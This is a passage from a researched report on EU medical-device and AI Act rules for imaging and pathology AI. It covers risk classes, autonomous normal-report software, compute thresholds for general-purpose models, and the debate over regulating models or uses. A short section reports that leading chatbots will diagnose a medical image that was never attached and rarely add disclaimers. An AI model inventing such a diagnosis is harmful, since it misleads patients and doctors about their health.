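One of the five authors works for Philips, which has reason to dislike competition from exempt software. But the warning about suppliers is convincing, and much the same as Mosaic's complaint. If 50 hospitals each signed as the maker of one vendor's model, 50 small quality departments would be checking a product they had not built.

### Ordinary chatbots

A doctor or patient can also upload a scan to a general chatbot without any fine-tuning. The makers mostly disclaim this use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was meant to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. But warnings within chatbots' answers have become rarer. Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford tested successive models on medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, for *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety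 messaging in generative AI models* (2025). The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 20 per cent in 2023 to about 1 per cent in 2025.

There is no good public count of how often people ask chatbots to interpret medical images. OpenAI has said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, but that figure covers every kind of health question. Asadi's team found that leading models will diagnose an image that was never attached, which illustrates the risk to individual users.

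In the United States, a disclaimer doesn't settle a product's intended use. In October 2024 Elon Musk invited people to submit X-rays, MRI and PET scans to Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, and said it was already accurate. The FDA could treat a statement like that as evidence that the chatbot is intended for medical use. A doctor who relies on a chatbot can't easily claim the protection for off-label use, because the chatbot's maker denies that it is a medical device.

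According to MDCG, the EU's MDR and IVDR generally don't regulate how a professional uses a device, although national law may. But Article 5(5) applies once a health institution assigns a new medical purpose to a product. One radiologist who tries a chatbot on a difficult case would probably fall outside device law, while a hospital that told all its radiologists to use it would have to meet the conditions for an in-house device. The hospital would have trouble meeting them for a model it rents over the internet, because it can't examine the training data and the supplier may replace the model.

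Mosaic's petition would change little for chatbots, because it concerns models that companies design and market for medical images. A company that trains a model specifically for scans could therefore take on more duties than one that sells a general model that reads them less well. GPT-5.4 read scans less well than Neuro-VL in most of Zhao's comparisons.

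## How EU device law classifies imaging and pathology software

A company that wants to sell a chest X-ray reader in the European Union first decides whether the software is a medical device, then whether the MDR or the IVDR covers it, and then which risk class it belongs to. All three decisions depend mainly on the purpose the company states for the software. The company doesn't have to find an older product to compare it with. If the software is in class IIa or higher under the MDR, or class B or higher under the IVDR, a notified body has to check the company's evidence before the company can add the CE mark.

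Companies mostly work from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. The revision of 17 June 2025 clarified the 2019 text without changing its substance, according to Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025). The guidance now explicitly includes medical AI in its scope but has no separate classes for it.

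### Is the software a device?

Software is a device only if it does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, and does so for a medical purpose that benefits individual patients. The likelihood of harm affects its risk class, but not whether it is a device. A program that tracks a laboratory's workload isn't a device because it isn't about any one patient. A slide viewer that only displays, annotates and shares images isn't a device either, but it becomes one if it processes the images to help with diagnosis. The FDA is stricter and treats viewing software as part of a regulated slide-imaging system.

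The EU also has no equivalent of the American decision support exclusion. A program that only types up a radiologist's findings counts as word processing and falls outside device law. If it adds a recommendation for the patient, it becomes decision support software, which the Medical Device Coordination Group counts as a device even if it never processes an image. The distinction between reading images and reading text therefore matters little in Europe, though it matters a great deal to the FDA. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* describes Prof. Valmed, a chatbot with a class IIb certificate that uses a large language model to search validated medical sources and answer professionals' questions with references.

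### Rule 11

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the class for most medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention (class IIb), or death or an irreversible deterioration in health (class III). The guidance narrows this to harm that is "reasonably likely" if the software's information is wrong. Without that limit, nearly any diagnostic program could fall into class III, because almost any missed disease can occasionally be fatal.

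The guidance also includes a table adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from around the world.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Class I is missing because the table covers only software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The group's examples of class I software are a fertility app and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have trouble communicating.

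The pneumothorax model that could fall into three FDA categories has fewer possible classifications under Rule 11. The IMDRF counts both triage and help with diagnosis as driving clinical management, and a collapsed lung can be critical, so the alert and the labelled outline would probably both fall into class IIb. The product would move to class III if its maker claimed that the software itself makes the diagnosis on which treatment depends. The Medical Device Coordination Group assigns class III to software that diagnoses acute stroke from images for treatment decisions.

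Moving from class IIb to class III is expensive because the MDR normally requires the maker of a class III device to run a clinical investigation, while a class IIb maker can more often rely on existing data. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their software as helping a doctor who makes the diagnosis. The group also gives a class III example for cancer, software that controls a laser scanner and analyses the images for melanoma. Yet eyonis LCS, which detects and characterises lung nodules on low-dose CT, is in class IIb, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software*. A missed lung cancer is no less dangerous than a missed melanoma, so the lower class probably reflects the software's role as an aid to the radiologist.

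Rule 11 doesn't mention how a model works or how its maker trained it. These four products all have class IIb certificates:

| Product | Input | Output | Who reads the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyonis LCS | Low-dose chest CT | Nodules and their characteristics | Radiologist |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR | Chest X-ray | Many findings | Radiologist |
| Oxipit ChestLink | Chest X-ray | Final report, if normal | Nobody, if normal |
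| Prof. Valmed | A professional's question | Referenced answer | No image involved |

The Annalise entry comes from Harrison.ai's *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE mark under MDR Class IIb*. A hospital can evidently learn little from a class IIb certificate about the technology or how much a human checks.

### Cancer diagnosis under the IVDR

The IVDR has classes A to D, with D the strictest. Rule 3(h) places tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer in class C. The guidance applies this rule to software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious.

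This rule leaves a maker less room to lower the class by rewording its claim. Software that marks suspicious areas on a prostate biopsy and software that writes the diagnosis are both in class C, as long as their purpose is to diagnose cancer. The architecture does not affect the class here either, so an older neural network and a head on Virchow2 would get the same one.

The maker of a class C device must also publish a summary of safety and performance. The MDR requires a similar summary only for class III devices and implants. A hospital can therefore expect more public evidence about a model that analyzes biopsies than about a class IIb model used to detect the same cancer on CT.

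### A lung-cancer tool that reads both

The separation between the two regulations works as long as each program reads one kind of data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a VLM to read a chest CT and a digitised biopsy slide from the same patient, and to write one paragraph about a nodule. The software is clearly a device. The company then works through the questions in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device Software?*, a flowchart based on the guidance:

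1. Does the software provide information of the kind that in vitro diagnostics provide, for example about a disease process or the likely response to a treatment? It does, so the IVDR could apply.
2. Do all the data come from in vitro diagnostic devices? They don't, because a CT scanner falls under the MDR.
3. Do the in vitro data substantially drive the intended purpose? If they do, the IVDR applies. Otherwise the MDR does.

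To answer the last question, the company must weigh how much each source contributes to the purpose. One of the group's examples is software that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement. It falls under the IVDR because the markers are decisive. Another example, a hospital risk score built on heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, falls under the MDR, even though users can add laboratory results. The lung tool could fall under either regulation, depending on what the company says it is for.

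| Stated purpose | Most important data | Regulation and likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the nodule is cancer, and of which type | The slide, which shows the cells | IVDR, class C |
| Judge whether a surgeon can remove the tumour | The CT, which shows its size, position and spread | MDR, class IIb or III |
| Estimate the risk that the cancer will return | Possibly both equally | Unclear |

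For the last purpose, the company could remove each input in turn and measure how much performance drops. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 with both inputs, 0.74 without the CT and 0.71 without the slide. The slide contributes more, but it is hard to argue that it "substantially" drives the result. If the company then retrained the model on more CT scans, the order might reverse, and the product could arguably switch regulations even though its purpose and users had stayed the same. Under the guidance, the weighing is qualitative, and there is no example with two images, so measurements like these could support the company's argument but not settle it.

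The choice affects how many notified bodies can assess the product. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counted 51 for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. The company could avoid the weighing by selling a CT module under the MDR and a slide module under the IVDR, because the group allows modules to be classified separately. But a module that combined the two results into one judgement would raise the same question, and combining them is the main reason to build such a model.

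### Writing a purpose for an open-ended model

The Medical Device Coordination Group wants the intended purpose to describe every medical function of the software unambiguously, and the maker needs clinical evidence for each medical claim. "Assists with the interpretation of medical images" would accurately describe a vision-language model (VLM), but the maker would then have to prove thousands of claims.

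A broad purpose can also raise the class of the whole product, because the strictest applicable rule determines it. If a model may comment on anything in a head CT, its purpose arguably includes diagnosing acute stroke, which would put the whole model in class III, including its functions for sinus infections. To keep the product in a lower class, the maker has to exclude stroke or put it in a separate module.

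A workable intended purpose for a drafting tool might read: "Drafts preliminary findings on chest CT scans of adults, limited to 40 listed findings, for a radiologist who reviews the images and edits the text. Not for emergency decisions." This names the scan, the patients, the user and the user's task, and the maker can gather evidence for each listed finding. But the software has to match the stated purpose, so the maker would have to fix the prompt and restrict the output. Otherwise the model could answer questions about findings outside the list, for which the maker has no evidence. The group also expects makers to reassess the software's status and class when they change its functions, so adding a finding can require a reassessment.

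For the evidence itself, the same group's guidance on clinical evaluation, which the European Commission publishes, draws on IMDRF work and has three parts. For the nodule finding in a drafting tool, the maker would show:

- **Valid clinical association:** the feature the software reports has an accepted link to disease, as a growing nodule does to lung cancer.
- **Technical performance:** the software produces the output accurately and reliably from scans of the kind it will receive.
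- **Clinical performance:** the output is useful for the intended patients and users, for example because radiologists find more cancers with it.

The IVDR has parallel requirements. The first part is easy for well-known findings, because textbooks already document the link. The other two are harder, because the maker needs enough positive scans for every listed finding and must also test how radiologists use the text. Outsiders can rarely see how a notified body handled these requirements, because Europe has no general counterpart to the summaries that the FDA posts with each 510(k).

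### Reports that no radiologist checks

On 29 March 2022 Oxipit (2022), a Lithuanian company, announced an EU class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. No FDA category for radiology software allows this. According to the device's entry in Beudamed, a mirror of the EU's device database, ChestLink generates the report without a radiologist reading the image if it is confident that the X-ray has no findings that need action. Otherwise the X-ray goes to a radiologist. ChestLink therefore never reports a disease on its own, and its dangerous error is missing one. In April 2026 the imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. A CE-certified Lunit product has a similar function for high-confidence normal X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Lunit updates chest x-ray software, secures CE mark*.

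On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certificate for "autonomous triage" in breast screening. Its software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97 per cent are normal, so the software could save a lot of reading time. The certificate covers only organised screening. It excludes women with symptoms and diagnostic work, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Use depends on each country's guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt the software immediately.

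Vara bases its safety case on past use and on a monitoring system called ATMON. The company cites PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in German screening, as important evidence. Until this certificate, though, Vara's software worked alongside radiologists, so PRAIM is indirect evidence for leaving them out. ATMON tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate (how often women are called back for more tests), and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits.

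Monitoring of this kind should catch a broken scanner or a sudden shift in results, but it is less likely to catch a small number of missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and normally finds 600 cancers. Chance alone can move that count by about 50 in either direction. If the software wrongly cleared 12 women whose cancers a radiologist would have found, the fall from 600 to 588 would look like ordinary variation. To detect the misses, the programme would have to count cancers that appear between screening rounds, which takes a year or more, and compare them with the number that followed double reading.

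Class IIb can include both ordinary detection software that assists a radiologist, who is the main protection against a missed cancer, and Vara's mode, where the radiologist is absent from part of the process. The FDA's proposed risk grid would separate the two by how independently they work. In Europe, the conditions on the certificate and the evidence that the notified body demands have to reflect the difference.

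### Report drafting in Europe

Report-drafting software reached Europe before current VLMs did. Oxipit's ChestEye got its CE mark in 2019 and produces a standardised preliminary text report covering 75 findings, according to MedImaging's *AI-Based Software for Chest X-Rays Receives CE Certification*. That certificate predates the MDR, which took effect in May 2021, so it is weak evidence of how a notified body would judge such a product today.

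On 12 November 2026, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced MDR certification for a2z-Drafter, which it calls the first product certified under the MDR for both detection and report drafting across CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The product covers 182 findings, compared with seven for the triage tool the company has cleared in the United States. On 1 December the company announced that DeepHealth would sell a2z-Drafter in the EU but only CT triage in the United States.

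The public evidence for the drafter covers much less than its list of findings. HIT Consultant reports that in a2z's study of drafts for abdominal and pelvic CT, reporting time fell by 17.8 per cent and radiologists' confidence rose by 14.8 per cent, though greater confidence helps only when the draft is right. The radiologists also detected more findings without a matching rise in false positives. The study didn't cover the head or chest.

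Neither certificate shows that a notified body has accepted a VLM that writes freely about a scan. A program that detects 182 findings with separate heads and puts the results into a template could produce text similar to that of a VLM restricted to the same list. Prof. Valmed shows that a product built on a language model can get a certificate, but it answers from a database of medical sources and doesn't interpret scans.

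### The proposed change to software classes

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would revise Rule 11. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), the change would put some software in lower classes, where makers would no longer need a notified body. In *EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*, A&O Shearman expects that significantly more software could fall into class I. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim is to match classes to clinical risk. The proposal would also loosen the conditions for hospital-made devices.

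If legislators keep to that aim, cancer detection and autonomous reporting should stay well above class I. The change would matter more for lower-risk tools, such as software that measures an organ or helps to monitor a mild condition. Exempting these from notified body review makes sense, but it relies on manufacturers to describe their products honestly. Relaxing Rule 11 would also widen the gap between how radiology and pathology software are classified if the IVDR's cancer rule stayed the same.

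The proposal would also change how certificates work. They would generally no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, in a way suited to each device's risk. If a maker updates its model often, the value of these reviews would depend on whether they cover the current version. The European Medicines Agency would support national authorities on borderline and classification questions, which could help with products like the lung tool.

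The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as pending in March 2026, and Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree on a text. Covington expected revisions and no change in force before the end of 2026. Until the rules change, companies must classify their software under the existing Rule 11.

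## How the EU AI Act treats the model and the product

A device's class under Rule 11 also largely decides how the EU AI Act treats it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act has separate rules for AI systems, based on how risky their use is, and for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, based on what they can do. The system is the finished product that a radiologist uses, and the model is the part that does the analysis. A company that trains a large VLM and sells a report-drafting tool built on it can have duties under both sets of rules.

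### High-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group wrote with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, shows which devices qualify.

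| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I software | Usually no | Usually no |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's own device under Article 5(5) | No | No |

A device's class determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but being high-risk never raises its class. Nearly all diagnostic imaging software needs assessment by a notified body, so nearly all of it is high-risk. A class IIa tool that measures an organ gets the same label as Vara's software, which clears mammograms without a radiologist. If legislators moved more software into class I, as the European Commission has proposed, that software would stop being high-risk without any change to the AI Act.

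The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly in Annex III, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that such software may also be a medical device. If a product falls under both lists, its maker follows the assessment procedure in device law.

### What the duties add to a device file

Device law already covers much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems. MDCG 2025-6 describes the additions as follows.

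| Subject | Device law already requires | The AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process throughout the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights, and bias in the data |
| Data | Sound clinical data that represent the intended patients | Standards for training, validation and test data |
| Records | Identifiers that trace each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of the software's operation |
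| Human control | Safe design and clear instructions | Ways for people to intervene, and limits the software can't override |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
| Monitoring after sale | Collecting performance data and correcting problems | Watching for interactions with other AI systems |

Hospitals have duties too. They must monitor how the software works and tell the maker about problems where relevant.

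The Medical Device Coordination Group wants makers to fit the AI requirements into their existing paperwork. A maker keeps one technical file for both laws and can add the AI requirements to its existing quality system. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in one assessment and follows its usual sampling rules. Before it issues a certificate, it examines at least one representative file for each group of similar class IIb devices and for each category of class IIa devices. A company with several similar tools could therefore get a certificate before anyone outside the company has read the AI documentation for every tool.

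The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. If a product keeps learning after sale, its maker can describe future changes in the technical file, and the notified body can assess them in advance. Those changes then don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

The data duty is harder to meet when another company trained the base model, because the device maker can document only its own fine-tuning data. Article 25(4) requires the maker and any supplier of a model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The FDA's proposed master file, by contrast, would be voluntary. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added fines for breaking Article 25(4). The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not of GPAI models, so an open slide encoder could be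 exempt while an open VLM that counts as a GPAI model would not be. It is unclear how the written agreement would work when a company downloads the VLM from a public website and never deals with its developer.

Under the same regulation, which notified bodies may assess a product also depends on the product's technology. Each body needs codes for the types of AI it is competent to assess. One code covers machine learning that processes images and video, excluding generative AI, and another covers generative systems, including those built on GPAI models. A pneumothorax alert that uses a head on an image encoder would probably need the first code, and a VLM that drafts the report would need the second. Notified bodies for devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

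### When a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition gives no way to measure generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use two signs that developers can check:

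- The developer used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train the model.
- The model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose $10^{23}$ FLOP because it is typical for a language model with about a billion parameters and a lot of training data. It treats the criterion as indicative. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but isn't general-purpose, because it performs only one narrow task. A model that misses the criterion can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

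The developer of a GPAI model has to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements. A licence that allows only research use doesn't qualify, though one with reasonable safety restrictions can. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

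The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, including to public health. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The exemptions for openly licensed models do not apply. The developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

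Under the guidelines, a company or hospital that modifies someone else's GPAI model becomes the provider of a new GPAI model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original poses systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original poses systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

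### Three worked cases

For large language models, the guidelines suggest this estimate of training compute $C$:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes during training. The three cases below use illustrative inputs, except for the size and tile count of Virchow2, the pathology encoder.

Virchow2, a slide encoder that produces no text, has 632 million parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion tiles. Suppose it splits each tile into 256 patches, which stand in for tokens, and processes each tile ten times.

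$$C \approx 6 \times (6.32 \times 10^{8}) \times (1.7 \times 10^{9} \times 256 \times 10) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22}$$

Virchow2's estimated training compute is about a sixth of the threshold. The estimate is rough because the formula is meant for language models, but Virchow2 would fail the criterion even with a hundred times more compute, since it generates no language, images or video. Its developer could fall under the model rules only if the encoder were exceptionally versatile. Finding tumours, grading them and predicting survival are different tasks, but they all involve tissue slides, and the Commission excludes a weather model for similar reasons.

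**An open medical VLM.** Suppose a developer starts with its own language model, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. That training took

$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The developer then adds an image encoder and trains the model on a million scans with reports, at 2,000 tokens each, five times. This adds about $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The VLM is presumably a GPAI model, and almost all the compute that makes it one went into training on general text. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the medical version doesn't count as a new model. If the licence qualifies as open, the developer has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary, not the documentation that a device maker would find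 most useful.

The outcome could differ for a VLM that can only write chest X-ray reports. Its developer could argue that, like the speech transcriber, it does one job. That argument would be weaker for MedGemma, which handles several kinds of medical image.

A hospital downloads that VLM and lightly fine-tunes it with three passes over 200,000 of its own X-rays and reports, at 1,000 tokens each.

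$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{19}$$

The main limit is a third of the original compute, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, which is about 8,000 times what the hospital used. If the hospital didn't know the original figure, the fallback limit would be $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, still more than 1,000 times what it used. It would need about 1.7 billion reports to reach the main limit.

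The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, the type used in the Commission's example, would perform about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations in a week at half their peak speed, which is 100 times below the limit. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

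The hospital therefore has no duties as a model provider. If it uses the tool only in-house and meets the device-law conditions in Article 5(5), the tool isn't high-risk either. The Act's bans and its duty to support staff's understanding of AI still apply. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board have promised more guidance on in-house AI because of its "inherent possible risks".

### Compute and clinical risk

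The training compute threshold does not track clinical risk, and the Commission doesn't claim that it does. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. Comparing products that could miss the same disease makes this mismatch clear.

| Product | Do the model rules apply? | Is the product high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cancer detector on a slide encoder | Probably not | Yes |
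| Company's report-drafting tool on an open VLM | Yes, to the VLM's developer | Yes |
| Hospital's own drafting tool on the same VLM | Yes, to the VLM's developer | No |
| General chatbot to which a doctor uploads a scan | Yes | Generally not |

The one-third rule is a poor guide to clinical safety. Suppose the hospital's old reports often left out small air leaks around the lung. Fine-tuning on them could teach the model to leave them out too, using about one eight-thousandth of the compute that would make the hospital a provider. A modification above the limit could be harmless, for example if it mostly taught the model more languages. The rule better suits its stated purpose of finding modifications large enough to change a model's general abilities.

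The model rules can still help device makers by requiring the developer of a shared model to give them information. If the kind of VLM that Mosaic complains about were sold in Europe and qualified as GPAI, the company selling it would at least have to document it for customers who build on it. But the compute used to train a model is a weak guide to how many products share it. Dozens of cancer tests could use one slide encoder and inherit its blind spots while the encoder's developer had no obligations under the model rules. From 2028, Article 25(4) would cover some of these cases, because it applies to any model in a high-risk product unless the supplier releases it free as open source.

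The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power is unlikely to apply to medical encoders, since the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission says it will keep looking for better criteria and may use benchmarks in future.

A single product can also have two supervisors. The European Commission's AI Office supervises GPAI models and some systems that the models' developers build on them. The 2026 amendment excludes products under the Annex I laws from the AI Office's exclusive authority over systems. If one company makes a GPAI model and a drafting tool, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the tool. A fault in the model that only shows up in reports on patients would concern both supervisors.

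### The dispute over Annex I

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which has covered medical devices from the start. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and legislators or the Commission are supposed to write matching requirements into the product's own law later.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly to delay the duties on high-risk AI systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's December proposal to reform device law would also move the MDR and the IVDR to Section B of Annex I. Parliament tried to make the same move sooner, through the Omnibus, and Medical Device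 Network reports that it voted for this by a large majority on 26 March 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the disagreement over Annex I then delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April.

Parliament lost that point, and devices stayed in Section A under the agreement of 7 May, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Parliament approved the text in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

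The European Union's final text keeps medical devices in Section A. It moves only machinery from Section A to Section B, and it names the MDR and the IVDR as examples of Section A laws. Articles written between March and May may suggest that devices have moved or are about to. The high-risk duties will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the date given in MDCG 2025-6.

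The final text also changed the treatment of software already on sale. MDCG 2025-6 had applied the deadline to each unit, so copies first sold after it would have had to comply. Now, a company that lawfully puts one unit on the market before August 2028 can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers of drafting tools a reason to launch early and then put off major changes, such as moving to a better base model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline would cover tools intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

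### The arguments for and against moving devices

Device companies argue that they already go through a full assessment and that a second law covering the same products adds cost without making patients safer. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, says in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that Parliament did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices, which would instead reach companies through device law. The association also warned that without a delay the duties would start before the standards needed to meet them existed. Raposo (2026) criticises the Act more broadly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that it regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

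The case for direct duties is that device law was not written with AI in mind. MDCG 2025-6 says the MDR and the IVDR don't explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Omnibus lists such risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. It says the Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and that companies can already merge the two sets of risk and quality procedures.

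The AI Act's high-risk rules overlap heavily with device law on risk management and quality systems, where the authorities recommend a single process. They overlap less on logs and training data, and least on the supplier's duties under Article 25(4), the part of the high-risk rules that matters most for products built on foundation models. Device law makes the manufacturer control its suppliers but doesn't put a comparable duty on the company that trained the base model.

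Legislators left the details of the compromise to the Commission. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which of the Act's duties can be limited for products whose own laws give equal or better protection. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of requirements by 1 August 2027. If the Commission goes through the duties one by one, it will have to check the industry's claim of duplication against the text of device law. It could also limit the supplier's duties, but only if it found equivalents in device law.

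The device-law proposal could still reverse the outcome. The European Commission's text would move devices to Section B, where Article 25 doesn't apply. The model rules would stay in force, but most slide encoders fall outside them, so their developers would have no direct duties under the Act unless device law adopted the supplier rules. For machinery, legislators avoided a gap by requiring the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A specialist told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain whether the MDR would ever include all of the Act's requirements, and expected a "disorderly transition" if devices moved.

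## Should rules attach to the model or to its use?

Device law starts from what a product is for, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models start from what a model can do. Legal and medical scholars disagree about which starting point is better. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check, such as whether products that share a base model fail on the same patients.

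### The case for regulating use

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for rules on use. Software that screens job applicants and software that scores loans carry similar risks of unfairness, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size and training compute. Those properties are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues call rules based on them "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

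People who would attach rules to the use think testing works best when it is done for a specific use. A developer who trains a classifier to find collapsed lungs knows what to test, whereas someone testing a general model has to pick sample tasks. The results can also change once another company fine-tunes the model or rewrites the prompt. The FDA's preference for testing the finished device rests on similar reasoning.

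Medical studies show that the same model can pose different risks in different uses. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes classifiers trained on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Among healthy children under 11, false alarms rose steadily as age fell, whichever of four adult datasets the classifier was trained on. The same classifier could therefore be acceptable in an adult clinic and unsafe in a children's hospital. Risk also depends on the information the model receives. In *MC-CXR* (2026), a test of ten VLMs, a misleading preliminary note reversed 78.1 per cent of the answers that the models had got right from the X-ray alone, so a product that passes such notes to the model is riskier than one that doesn't.

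Technical definitions also become outdated, and companies can design around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, producing crops with similar commercial traits that the law didn't cover. A strict rule for "generative" radiology software could similarly push companies to draft reports with detection heads and a template.

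Some proponents of regulating use accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their main example is bioweapons. A commercial chest X-ray tool would not meet the first condition, because device law already covers it. A general chatbot that patients upload scans to comes closer, because its maker claims no medical use.

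### The case for regulating the model

One argument for attaching rules to the model is that products built on it can share its faults. This argument goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their work, a scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when all adopt it, because they then make the same mistakes. If five imaging companies build on one encoder, a regulator that corrects the encoder fixes five products at once.

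Rules on use can also fail to reach the company with the most control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds a day. The police could pursue every case without any consequence for the developer whose model made the frauds possible. In imaging, the FDA could force one triage product off the market while other products kept using the same base model.

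A third argument is that an intended purpose doesn't limit a general model. Petročnik, Palmieri and Marot (2023) made this point about the draft AI Act, whose high-risk test for medical software depends on an intended purpose that a general model lacks. The discussion paper *Safe before sale* (2024) went further, exploring how the FDA's framework, including advance approval of test protocols, could apply to foundation models themselves.

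### Do products on one base model fail on the same cases?

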